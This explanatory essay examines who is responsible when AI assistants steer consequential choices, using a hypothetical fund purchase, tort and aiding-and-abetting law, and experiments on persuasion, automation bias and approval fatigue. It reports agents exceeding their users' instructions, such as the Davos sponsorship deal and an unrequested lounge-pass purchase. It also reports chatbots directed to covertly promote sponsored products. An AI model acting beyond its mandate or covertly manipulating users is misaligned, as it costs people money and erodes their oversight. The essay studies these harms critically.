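# Responsibility for AI that facilitates consequential decisions without executing them

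## Facilitating a decision without executing it

An AI system facilitates a decision when it makes a person's choice or act easier or more likely, by informing, recommending, preparing or prompting, but leaves the act to that person. It executes a decision when it performs the act itself, such as placing an order or sending a payment. An assistant facilitates when it compares mortgages or fills in a tax return for someone else to sign. If the mortgage or the return turns out badly, the person who took the last step usually bears the loss, and the company behind the assistant can cite that step in its defense. How far the last step should excuse the company is a question for tort law (the law of civil wrongs), financial and consumer regulation, and ethics. AI developers also face this question, because they choose what behavior to train into their systems.

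### Ana's order

Ana, a hypothetical 68-year-old investor, asks an AI assistant where to invest $50,000. It recommends a fund that charges 2% a year. A similar fund charges 0.1%, so she would pay about $950 more in the first year by following the recommendation. The recommended fund also charges 5%, or $2,500, if she withdraws her money. The fund's seller pays the assistant's provider (the company that develops the assistant or offers it to users) a commission of 1%, or $500. The assistant fills in the order, and Ana clicks "Buy".

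Her loss is hard to undo. If she discovers the cheaper fund a week later, she must pay $2,500 to save roughly $950 a year, so she needs more than two and a half years to break even, ignoring any growth in the fund. This can happen without anyone lying, because the assistant may have described the fund accurately and never mentioned the cheaper one.

### Five degrees of involvement

Ana's assistant recommended a fund and prepared the order. It could have done less, or more.

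| Degree | What the assistant does | What Ana still does |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Lists funds and their charges | Compares, picks a fund, fills in the order, buys |
| Recommend | Names the 2% fund as the one for her | Accepts or rejects it, fills in the order, buys |
| Prepare | Fills in the order for the 2% fund | Checks the order, clicks "Buy" |
| Prompt | Urges her to finish the waiting order | Clicks, or holds off |
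| Execute | Places the order | Finds out afterwards |

An assistant that only informs can cause harm by getting a fact wrong or leaving one out, and that can be enough to make a company liable for damages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. Although the chatbot had not booked the flights, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

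Recommending introduces steering, which means influencing which option a person picks through selection, order, framing, defaults or persuasion. The $500 commission matters at this stage because it gives the provider a reason to prefer one fund. Preparing the order saves Ana effort, but it also removes some of the moments when she might have noticed the 2%. A prompt adds no information about the fund, but it can change when she decides and how long she thinks first.

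When an AI executes a decision itself, the user loses the chance to veto it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

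The five degrees rank how much the assistant does, not how much it influences the choice. An assistant that only informs can leave the 0.1% fund off its list, and that omission may influence the choice more than repeated reminders would.

Engineers' scales of automation show how small the difference between approving an action and performing it can be. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At one level, the computer suggests a single alternative; at the next, it executes that suggestion if the human approves. Ana's click fits either level, since it can be described as placing an order that the assistant had drafted or as approving an order that software then sent. The assistant's role counts as facilitation because nothing happens without her final click.

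*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Ana is closest to an approver, but an older refinement of the 1978 scale describes her position better. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and executing it. Ana's assistant did nearly all of the first three stages but played no part in executing the action.

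### Who might answer, and why the AI cannot

Four parties might be responsible for Ana's loss. The developer trained the model. The deployer built it into the product Ana used (one company can be both, and "provider" means either). The seller markets the fund and paid the commission. The user is Ana, who bears the loss if nobody else has to cover it. The parties often divide the risk by contract, and the stronger party tends to write the contract. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm.

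The assistant cannot be a defendant, because a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company that can own property and owe duties. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that no AI system has that status yet. The closest exceptions are laws in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands that recognize certain organizations run through software, but not any AI inside them. Blycha and colleagues see enforcement as the main obstacle to legal personhood for AI, because a court cannot punish an AI system in a way that would make it keep the law. Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission" and rejected.

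*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) expresses little doubt that a state could change this by giving AI systems some kind of legal personality, but that would do little for Ana. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI person without assets of its own could not pay a judgment, and that when a model runs in many copies, nobody can tell which copy is the person. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), adds that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split its business among many of them, each with hardly any capital, and keep most of the protection of limited liability. Ana might then win her case against an entity with almost no money to pay her.

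Some lawmakers are moving the other way. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky state representative is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. California has gone further. Since the start of 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people, so a company could still blame Ana.

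### Duty, causation and the acts of others

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. California's general rule, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of the AI bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. Ana's lawyer would rely on the rule, and the provider's lawyer would rely on the exception.

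Liability for a careless statement depends on more than a duty of care. In *Moffatt*, the customer had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline was careless in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance led to a loss. Moffatt proved all five. The correct policy was elsewhere on the same website, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. Ana would struggle to show that the assistant's statements were untrue, inaccurate or misleading. If everything it told her about the fund was accurate, she would have to argue that it misled her by leaving out the cheaper fund and the commission, or that the provider had a duty to do more than give her accurate information.

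The carelessness must have caused the loss. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing law applies to non-deliberate harm from AI. It does not bind judges, but they are likely to consult it. Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, gives the usual test, under which a person is liable only for loss that would not have occurred "but for" their act or omission, and only if no intervening act breaks the chain of causation. If Ana had already chosen the 2% fund after seeing an advertisement, the assistant's recommendation would not have caused her loss. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a looser test, "material contribution", for cases in which several parties each breach a duty and add to a single harm, though no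 one contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself.

An intervening act is a later free act by another person that may cut off an earlier party's liability. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Deka Chambers, 2026) reports that the English statement compares an autonomous AI to a child on this point. Courts do not usually treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the chain of causation, so an AI system's unpredictable output need not free its developer from liability. That comparison helps a claimant when the AI acts last. Here, Ana acted last, and she is an adult with full legal capacity, so her click is a much better candidate for an intervening act than anything a child or a chatbot does. However, the recommendation was meant to produce that click. Moffatt's booking did not free Air Canada from liability, because the harm came about through the customer's reliance.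 A court deciding Ana's claim would have to choose between these two views of her click.

It would also have to identify whose wrong it addressed. Direct liability is for one's own breach of duty, while secondary liability is for helping or inducing someone else's wrong. Yao relies on section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of case law. Under that section, a person can be liable for acting on a common design with a wrongdoer, for knowingly giving substantial assistance or encouragement to another's breach, or for substantially assisting a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own. Ana's purchase was unwise but wronged nobody, so the provider did not assist any wrong of hers. Her claim has to rest on the provider's own carelessness or on misconduct by the seller that the provider assisted. If she had been a trustee investing her brother's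 money, a careless purchase might have wronged him, and the provider could then have faced secondary liability for assisting it.

### Blame, payment and conduct

Who is to blame, who must pay, and who should have behaved differently are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Blame depends on what people knew, wanted and neglected. Ana may deserve a little for not reading the charges, and whoever let a commission influence the recommendation deserves more. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, warn of moral "crumple zones", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. The person who clicks last could easily be blamed in this way.

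A party can owe compensation without being at fault. Under English law a hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, and Mishcon de Reya report that it would probably be liable if an AI system harmed a patient, even if using the system was not negligent. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and replace disputes over causation with strict or no-fault schemes, because human and machine contributions often cannot be separated. A claimant's own fault can also reduce the compensation. In the English statement's example, a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists would probably receive less in damages. If a court put a quarter of the fault on Ana, her $950 would become $712.50.

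The question of conduct concerns future behavior. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. In Ana's case, that was the assistant, which could have mentioned the 0.1% fund in one sentence, whereas Ana would first have had to suspect that such a fund existed. Of the three questions, only this one applies to the assistant's own behavior. The assistant cannot pay compensation, and blaming it achieves nothing, but its developer can train it to act differently. Even if a court held that Ana's click broke the chain of causation and that nobody owed her compensation, the assistant should still have mentioned the cheaper fund.

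### What the final click settles

Ana's click matters because it gives her consent, turning a draft into her purchase, and people who agree to a price cannot normally complain later that it was high. It also gives her control. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable under English law the more its system can do without human input, and a click is human input. Yao would require an agent to describe any irreversible or financially material step and wait for approval before taking it, which would have stopped the Davos sponsorship. Adults should also be free to make their own choices, even bad ones. A provider held responsible for every regretted purchase would have good reason to stop giving advice, or to argue with customers who want the expensive fund for reasons of their own.

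Ana's case only partly meets the conditions these reasons depend on. A person consents only to what she knows she is agreeing to, and Ana agreed to buy a fund, not to take advice from a company that the seller was paying. Her control was also narrow. Yao distinguishes an AI following a human's instructions from a human following an AI's. When the human follows the AI, the system controls what to do, while the human controls how to do it and whether to do it at all. Ana's assistant also filled in the form, so she controlled only whether to go ahead. Her freedom of choice was limited too, because she had only one fund in front of her.

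Yao finds that the law requires professionals to question a consultant's advice before acting on it, but only as far as the advice lets them see its sources and uncertainty. If a lawyer's duty has that limit, a retired saver can hardly have a stricter duty to question an AI's advice, especially since people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking.

How much Ana's click weakens her complaint therefore depends heavily on what the order page shows. If it shows the 2%, the exit charge, the $500 and the cheaper fund in plain type, and she still clicks, she loses most of her complaint, though she might fairly ask why the assistant recommended that fund. If it shows only a fund's name and a button, her click is evidence of little more than her trust in the assistant.

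## How an AI steers a choice and how people check it

Ana's click would matter more if she had made up her own mind and the assistant had only saved her typing. How likely that is depends on how strongly assistants influence choices in general. An AI's influence on a choice is how much it changes the probability that a person picks an option, compared with a neutral presentation of the same options.

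*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment close to Ana's case. The final sample was 3,700 people recruited online, 2,300 of whom chose between two made-up index funds. Both funds tracked the same index, but one paid out less on the same investment whatever the market did. Among investors without advice, 36.3% chose the worse fund, compared with 64.8% of those who saw it promoted by a chatbot presented as the bank's own.

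influence = 64.8% − 36.3% = 28.5 percentage points

Evidence that a chatbot strongly influenced a group does not establish that it changed a particular member's choice. If the chatbot dissuaded nobody from buying the worse fund, about 56 of every 100 people who bought it after the chatbot's advice would have bought it anyway. A court applying the "but for" test would want evidence about the particular buyer, such as a chat log in which she asked for the cheapest fund and the chatbot talked her out of it.

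The size of the chatbot's influence also depends on the baseline. When the same chatbot promoted the better fund, only 10.0% chose the worse one, so its influence measured against that baseline was 54.8 points. Ana's lawyer would compare her assistant with one that recommended the 0.1% fund, while the provider's lawyer would compare it with no assistant.

### Six ways to steer

An assistant can steer a choice before it recommends anything by limiting which options the person sees, and it can do this just by asking a question. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a shopping assistant that asks about the attribute on which a sponsored product excels. The user answers truthfully and the assistant bases its recommendation on her answer, but the product may be worse on something she cares about more and had no occasion to mention. Ana's assistant could ask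 how much she values a long track record and never bring up charges. The paper's test is synthetic, with no human shoppers, so the size of this effect on real buyers is unknown.

Ranking sponsored products first had surprisingly little effect in a large shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers pick a book from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so 20% of people would be expected to pick one by chance. When those books appeared at the top of ordinary search results, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot listed them first with neutral descriptions, 26.8% did.

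Framing had a much larger effect. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, and the five models tested were about equally effective. The models almost always praised the sponsored books, but the best predictors of a sponsored pick were caveats and warnings about the other books, or brief, flat descriptions of them. The researchers didn't assign these tactics, so this is a correlation. The models rarely made things up. An assistant could steer Ana away from the 0.1% fund in the same way using only true statements, for example that it is newer and has no local office.

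Advice from conversational AI can also change how much people spend. ProMarket describes an experiment in which 265 people had €15 to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon. Those who relied on the AI tended to spend more without getting better products.

A pre-filled default steers a choice because accepting it is easier than changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Ana could accept her order with one click, but to change it she would have had to find another fund and start again.

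Urgency leaves people less time to check. The evidence on its effects is thinner, and the closest comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. Time pressure did not make them switch from correct judgments to the AI's wrong ones more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. But a buyer told that an offer ends tonight may react differently from an expert working against a clock.

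Finally, an assistant can fit its argument to the person. Salvi and colleagues' models tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes much more often than they did other books, and readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book in conversations with more of this tailoring. Personal details are easy to get from chats. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) points out that a request for quick weeknight recipes may suggest that someone is a working parent, and that a full chat history could provide a detailed profile. An assistant can also tailor its argument without such a profile. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot knew how much the investor was putting in and what each fund charged, but no other personal details unless the investor volunteered them.

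### Who notices

Salvi and colleagues also asked participants whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of a participant's named books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing count as zero.

| Version of the shop | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
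| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion weakened it, but it still drew about twice as many people to sponsored books as chance would. The result for labels is more awkward for regulators because the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, even though participants had read a warning and could see which books carried the label.

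Greubel and colleagues got a similar result with money at stake. They told investors that the bank stood to gain from their choice, but not how much or from which fund, and the chatbot was as persuasive as one that declared no interest. A notice on Ana's order page naming the fund and the $500 commission would be more specific and might work better, although the book labels were specific too.

After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by only about five points. People may have been content with what they had picked, which is plausible when the sponsored book is a random novel that may be good. That explanation doesn't apply to the fund experiment, where payout was the only standard and everyone who chose the worse fund was worse off.

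### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI shifted agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

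The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accuracy mattered much less, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

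The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the AI's persuasive effect fades. Its effect on policy attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new decision to give was undetectable about four and a half months after the donation experiment. Fading helps a voter who has months to reconsider before an election, but it would not help Ana much, because she could place an order the same afternoon she was persuaded, and leaving the fund costs $2,500.

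A field experiment makes the danger look smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever it was relevant. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect at the edge of statistical significance. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the effects come to about 1 percentage point for the quiet persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

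The covert version failed largely because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject come up. Those who did usually saw a passing remark, and the researchers estimate that even their views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also noticed some of the bias, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

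Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy. That is less reassuring for shopping, because a person who asks which fund to buy has raised the subject herself and wants a long answer. Her situation is closer to another part of the same project, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favorably. Views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. Sellers may also be less restrained than propagandists by the fear of driving users away, since few shoppers in the book experiment sensed any bias.

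### Automation bias

Steering matters more because people don't reliably check what they are told. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ana made both when she bought the 2% fund and did not look for a cheaper one.

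Trained professionals make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

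Other studies find a much smaller effect. The tumor-cell experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* covered 560 assessments made with AI support. In 67 of them, the expert switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a correct judgment 38 times. The harmful switches make up about 7% of all assessments, but this figure is not directly comparable with the mammogram results because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. These experts also gave their own estimate before revising it, a difference in procedure that may matter.

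*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not copying from the chatbot. But similar notes are weak evidence of how the doctors would have handled a wrong suggestion.

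Differences in participants and their motives may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry. Ana differs from both groups because she has a great deal at stake but no training.

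### Approving by habit

Ana had only one request to approve, but people who let AI agents work for them may face hundreds, and they stop reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, calls this approval fatigue. Its coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

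Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore replaced one request in a coding session with a plainly dangerous command and had 1,053 paid testers work through the session. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace most of the prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Those two facts less easily explain the decline within sessions.

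Approval prompts can fail because they appear too often or because they don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid repeated prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader might not know what they were approving.

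In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds, who are closer to Ana, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extras. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose "ask me". When the assistant then asked about the extras, they approved 67%.

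That result is hard to explain by fatigue alone, because the people with standing rules saw fewer prompts and approved more. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's data cannot confirm this. The comparison is also inexact, since this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, including the one that let most of the extras through, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that she is checking anything.

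### What helps people catch bad advice

Expertise helps people resist bad AI advice, but not reliably. In a small simulation of breast-cancer assessments, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more senior trainees had far lower odds of automation bias. But in Greubel and colleagues' study, 87.7% of people investing larger amounts chose the better fund without advice, and only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse one. Some may have been using a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower management fee, that happened to give the right answer but that they could not defend in an argument.

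Giving reasons helps only if the person can easily check them. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more as checking gets harder, and that explanations sometimes raise trust in wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

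It also matters who supplies the reasons. The funds' fees came up in about 91% of the chatbot conversations in the fund experiment, so investors did get an explanation on the relevant subject, but it came from the system that was steering them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more informative approval screen helps people block forbidden actions by an AI agent. In the study, 80 volunteers decided whether the agent could take actions such as sending a file to an auditor. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set, sometimes in a way that only the earlier steps revealed. For example, the auditor was an approved recipient, but the file contained data that the user had said not to send. People approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions with an ordinary prompt, but only 24.2% with a screen that repeated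 the restriction and stated what the action would do. The design takes that statement from a separate record of events, never from the agent's own account.

With the clearer screen, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts brought them down to 32.5%, and the study was too small to show that the clearer layout did better. For Ana, the equivalent would be a line above the button saying that the fund will cost her about $950 more this year than a similar one and $2,500 to leave. Based on these results, such a line would stop many people, but a sizable minority would still click.

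Extra effort can make people more or less likely to over-rely on an AI's recommendation, depending on which step requires it. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research finding that people over-rely on the AI less when they are asked to commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. The labeling experiment showed that over-reliance increases when correcting a suggestion takes extra work. Ana's order page required effort at the wrong step, because she could buy with one click but needed an afternoon to compare options.

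Asking for approval at the right time may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse only 3% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval. Users may reject a good plan because they wanted something else, but the figure suggests that people do engage when they see a whole course of action while it is still easy to change.

### How free the final click is

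People in the experiments could reject the option an assistant promoted, and some did. When the bank's chatbot pushed the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one.

Across the whole group, 90.0% of investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 35.2% chose it when the chatbot promoted the other. Only the instruction to the chatbot had changed; the investors, the funds and the button were of the same kind in both cases. Whoever writes that instruction can decide the outcome for roughly half of the customers, though not what any particular one will do. A click under those conditions shows that the buyer did not object, but it is much weaker evidence that she judged the fund for herself.

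The same figures are evidence against treating every recommendation as a threat. Among investors putting in smaller amounts, only 28.1% found the better fund on their own, compared with 85.6% when the bank's chatbot recommended it. These investors gained from deferring to the chatbot, and a rule that discouraged providers from giving advice would take that gain away.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a $50,000 purchase. At the fund experiment's fees and average returns, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than ten pence, so many participants may reasonably have decided not to bother with the arithmetic. The books cost $7.40 on average, and Salvi and colleagues asked people not to look them up elsewhere. Someone investing her savings can take a week, read a comparison site or call her daughter. But a real assistant may be able to draw on months of her conversations,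 and its sponsor may pick products to suit her, whereas the researchers assigned sponsored books at random.

Higher stakes give people more reason to check, but they do not make checking easier. Large financial products are often harder to compare than eBooks, most people buy them rarely, and losses from a 2% charge build up too slowly for people to learn much from them. Having $50,000 at stake would make Ana more careful, but the difficulty of the comparison would make her more inclined to trust the assistant. No experiment described here measures which effect would be stronger.

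## Aiding and abetting

Suppose that Ana's fund is a fraud, and the seller pockets the money instead of investing it. The seller has wronged her, and the assistant's provider may also be liable if it helped. This form of secondary liability is called aiding and abetting. A helper can owe damages for the whole loss, so the provider could owe Ana $50,000, even though it would have earned only $500 from her purchase.

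### The civil test

The civil rule, section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers knowingly assisting another's breach of duty. Its best-known application is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1983. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, killed Michael Halberstam, who had caught him in the house. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, did not go on the burglaries, but she kept the accounts, typed letters and handled the money from selling the stolen goods. The court held her liable for the killing.

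In 2016, Congress adopted *Halberstam* as the framework for suits against people who help terrorists, and a suit of that kind brought the test to technology companies. The ruling in that suit, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), gives three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, while helping, of having a role in an illegal or wrongful activity.
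3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

*Halberstam* lists six factors for deciding whether assistance was substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of assistance, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the assistance lasted. Courts weigh these together, so a defendant who helped a great deal can be liable on weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa. Hamilton was absent when Halberstam died and nobody showed that she expected a killing, but she had helped for years. A helper is also liable for other wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of the one assisted, such as violence during a burglary.

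### Knowledge and purpose in criminal law

Criminal law usually requires the helper to want the crime to succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) restates the federal rule that a helper must take an affirmative step that furthers the crime and must intend to facilitate it. In Judge Learned Hand's 1938 wording, the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

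*People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California appeal, is the standard case on suppliers who know that a customer is using their goods or services to commit a crime. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it for their work. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, which requires an agreement and is a separate offense from aiding and abetting, but both offenses raise the same problem of how to treat a supplier who knows about the crime. The court upheld the dismissal of the charge because Lauria's knowledge did not show that he intended to further his customers' prostitution.

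The court said prosecutors could prove a supplier's purpose without a confession by showing that it charged criminals inflated prices, did a suspiciously large share of its business with them, or sold something with no lawful use. The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for a grave crime, as when an answering service knows that a customer is using it to collect a ransom. *Lauria* would therefore offer little protection to a company that actually knew a user was planning a murder.

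In the gun case, the U.S. Supreme Court used *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) as its example of real participation. The pharmacy in that case was convicted because of how much morphine it sold and how hard it pushed sales. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much by weight. It gave him special discounts on his biggest orders and kept pressing him to buy, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

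Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, compares two more recent prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited prostitution ads to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and three others were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

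In the guide, the comparison yields three signs of intent: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and how far the company built its business around them. A general-purpose chatbot is closer to FedEx on the last two, because most of its users use it lawfully. It can look more like Backpage on the first, because it may work through a user's plan line by line.

### Services open to everyone

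*Taamneh* arose from an attack on January 1, 2017, when a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, failed to remove it, and used recommendation algorithms that showed its material to the people most likely to be interested.

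The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the family had adequately alleged the first two elements, a wrong by the Islamic State and the companies' awareness of playing some role in its activities, but not knowing and substantial assistance. As alleged, the algorithms matched any content with any user likely to view it, so the Court treated them as part of the platforms' infrastructure rather than active help. The Court repeatedly noted that the Islamic State got the same service as any other user, the point that gives the Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test* its title.

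The Court left open that a platform might be liable if it "consciously and selectively" promoted a terrorist group's content, as might a company that provided a routine service in an unusual way. This matters for AI that steers users, because a chatbot instructed to promote one fund, like the bank's chatbot in the investment experiment, is not neutral between funds. But a provider can choose to promote a fund without knowing that it is a fraud, so Ana would still have to show what the provider knew.

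In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not dealers, Mexico had not identified which dealers were supplying traffickers, and by its own account the manufacturers treated honest and dishonest dealers alike.

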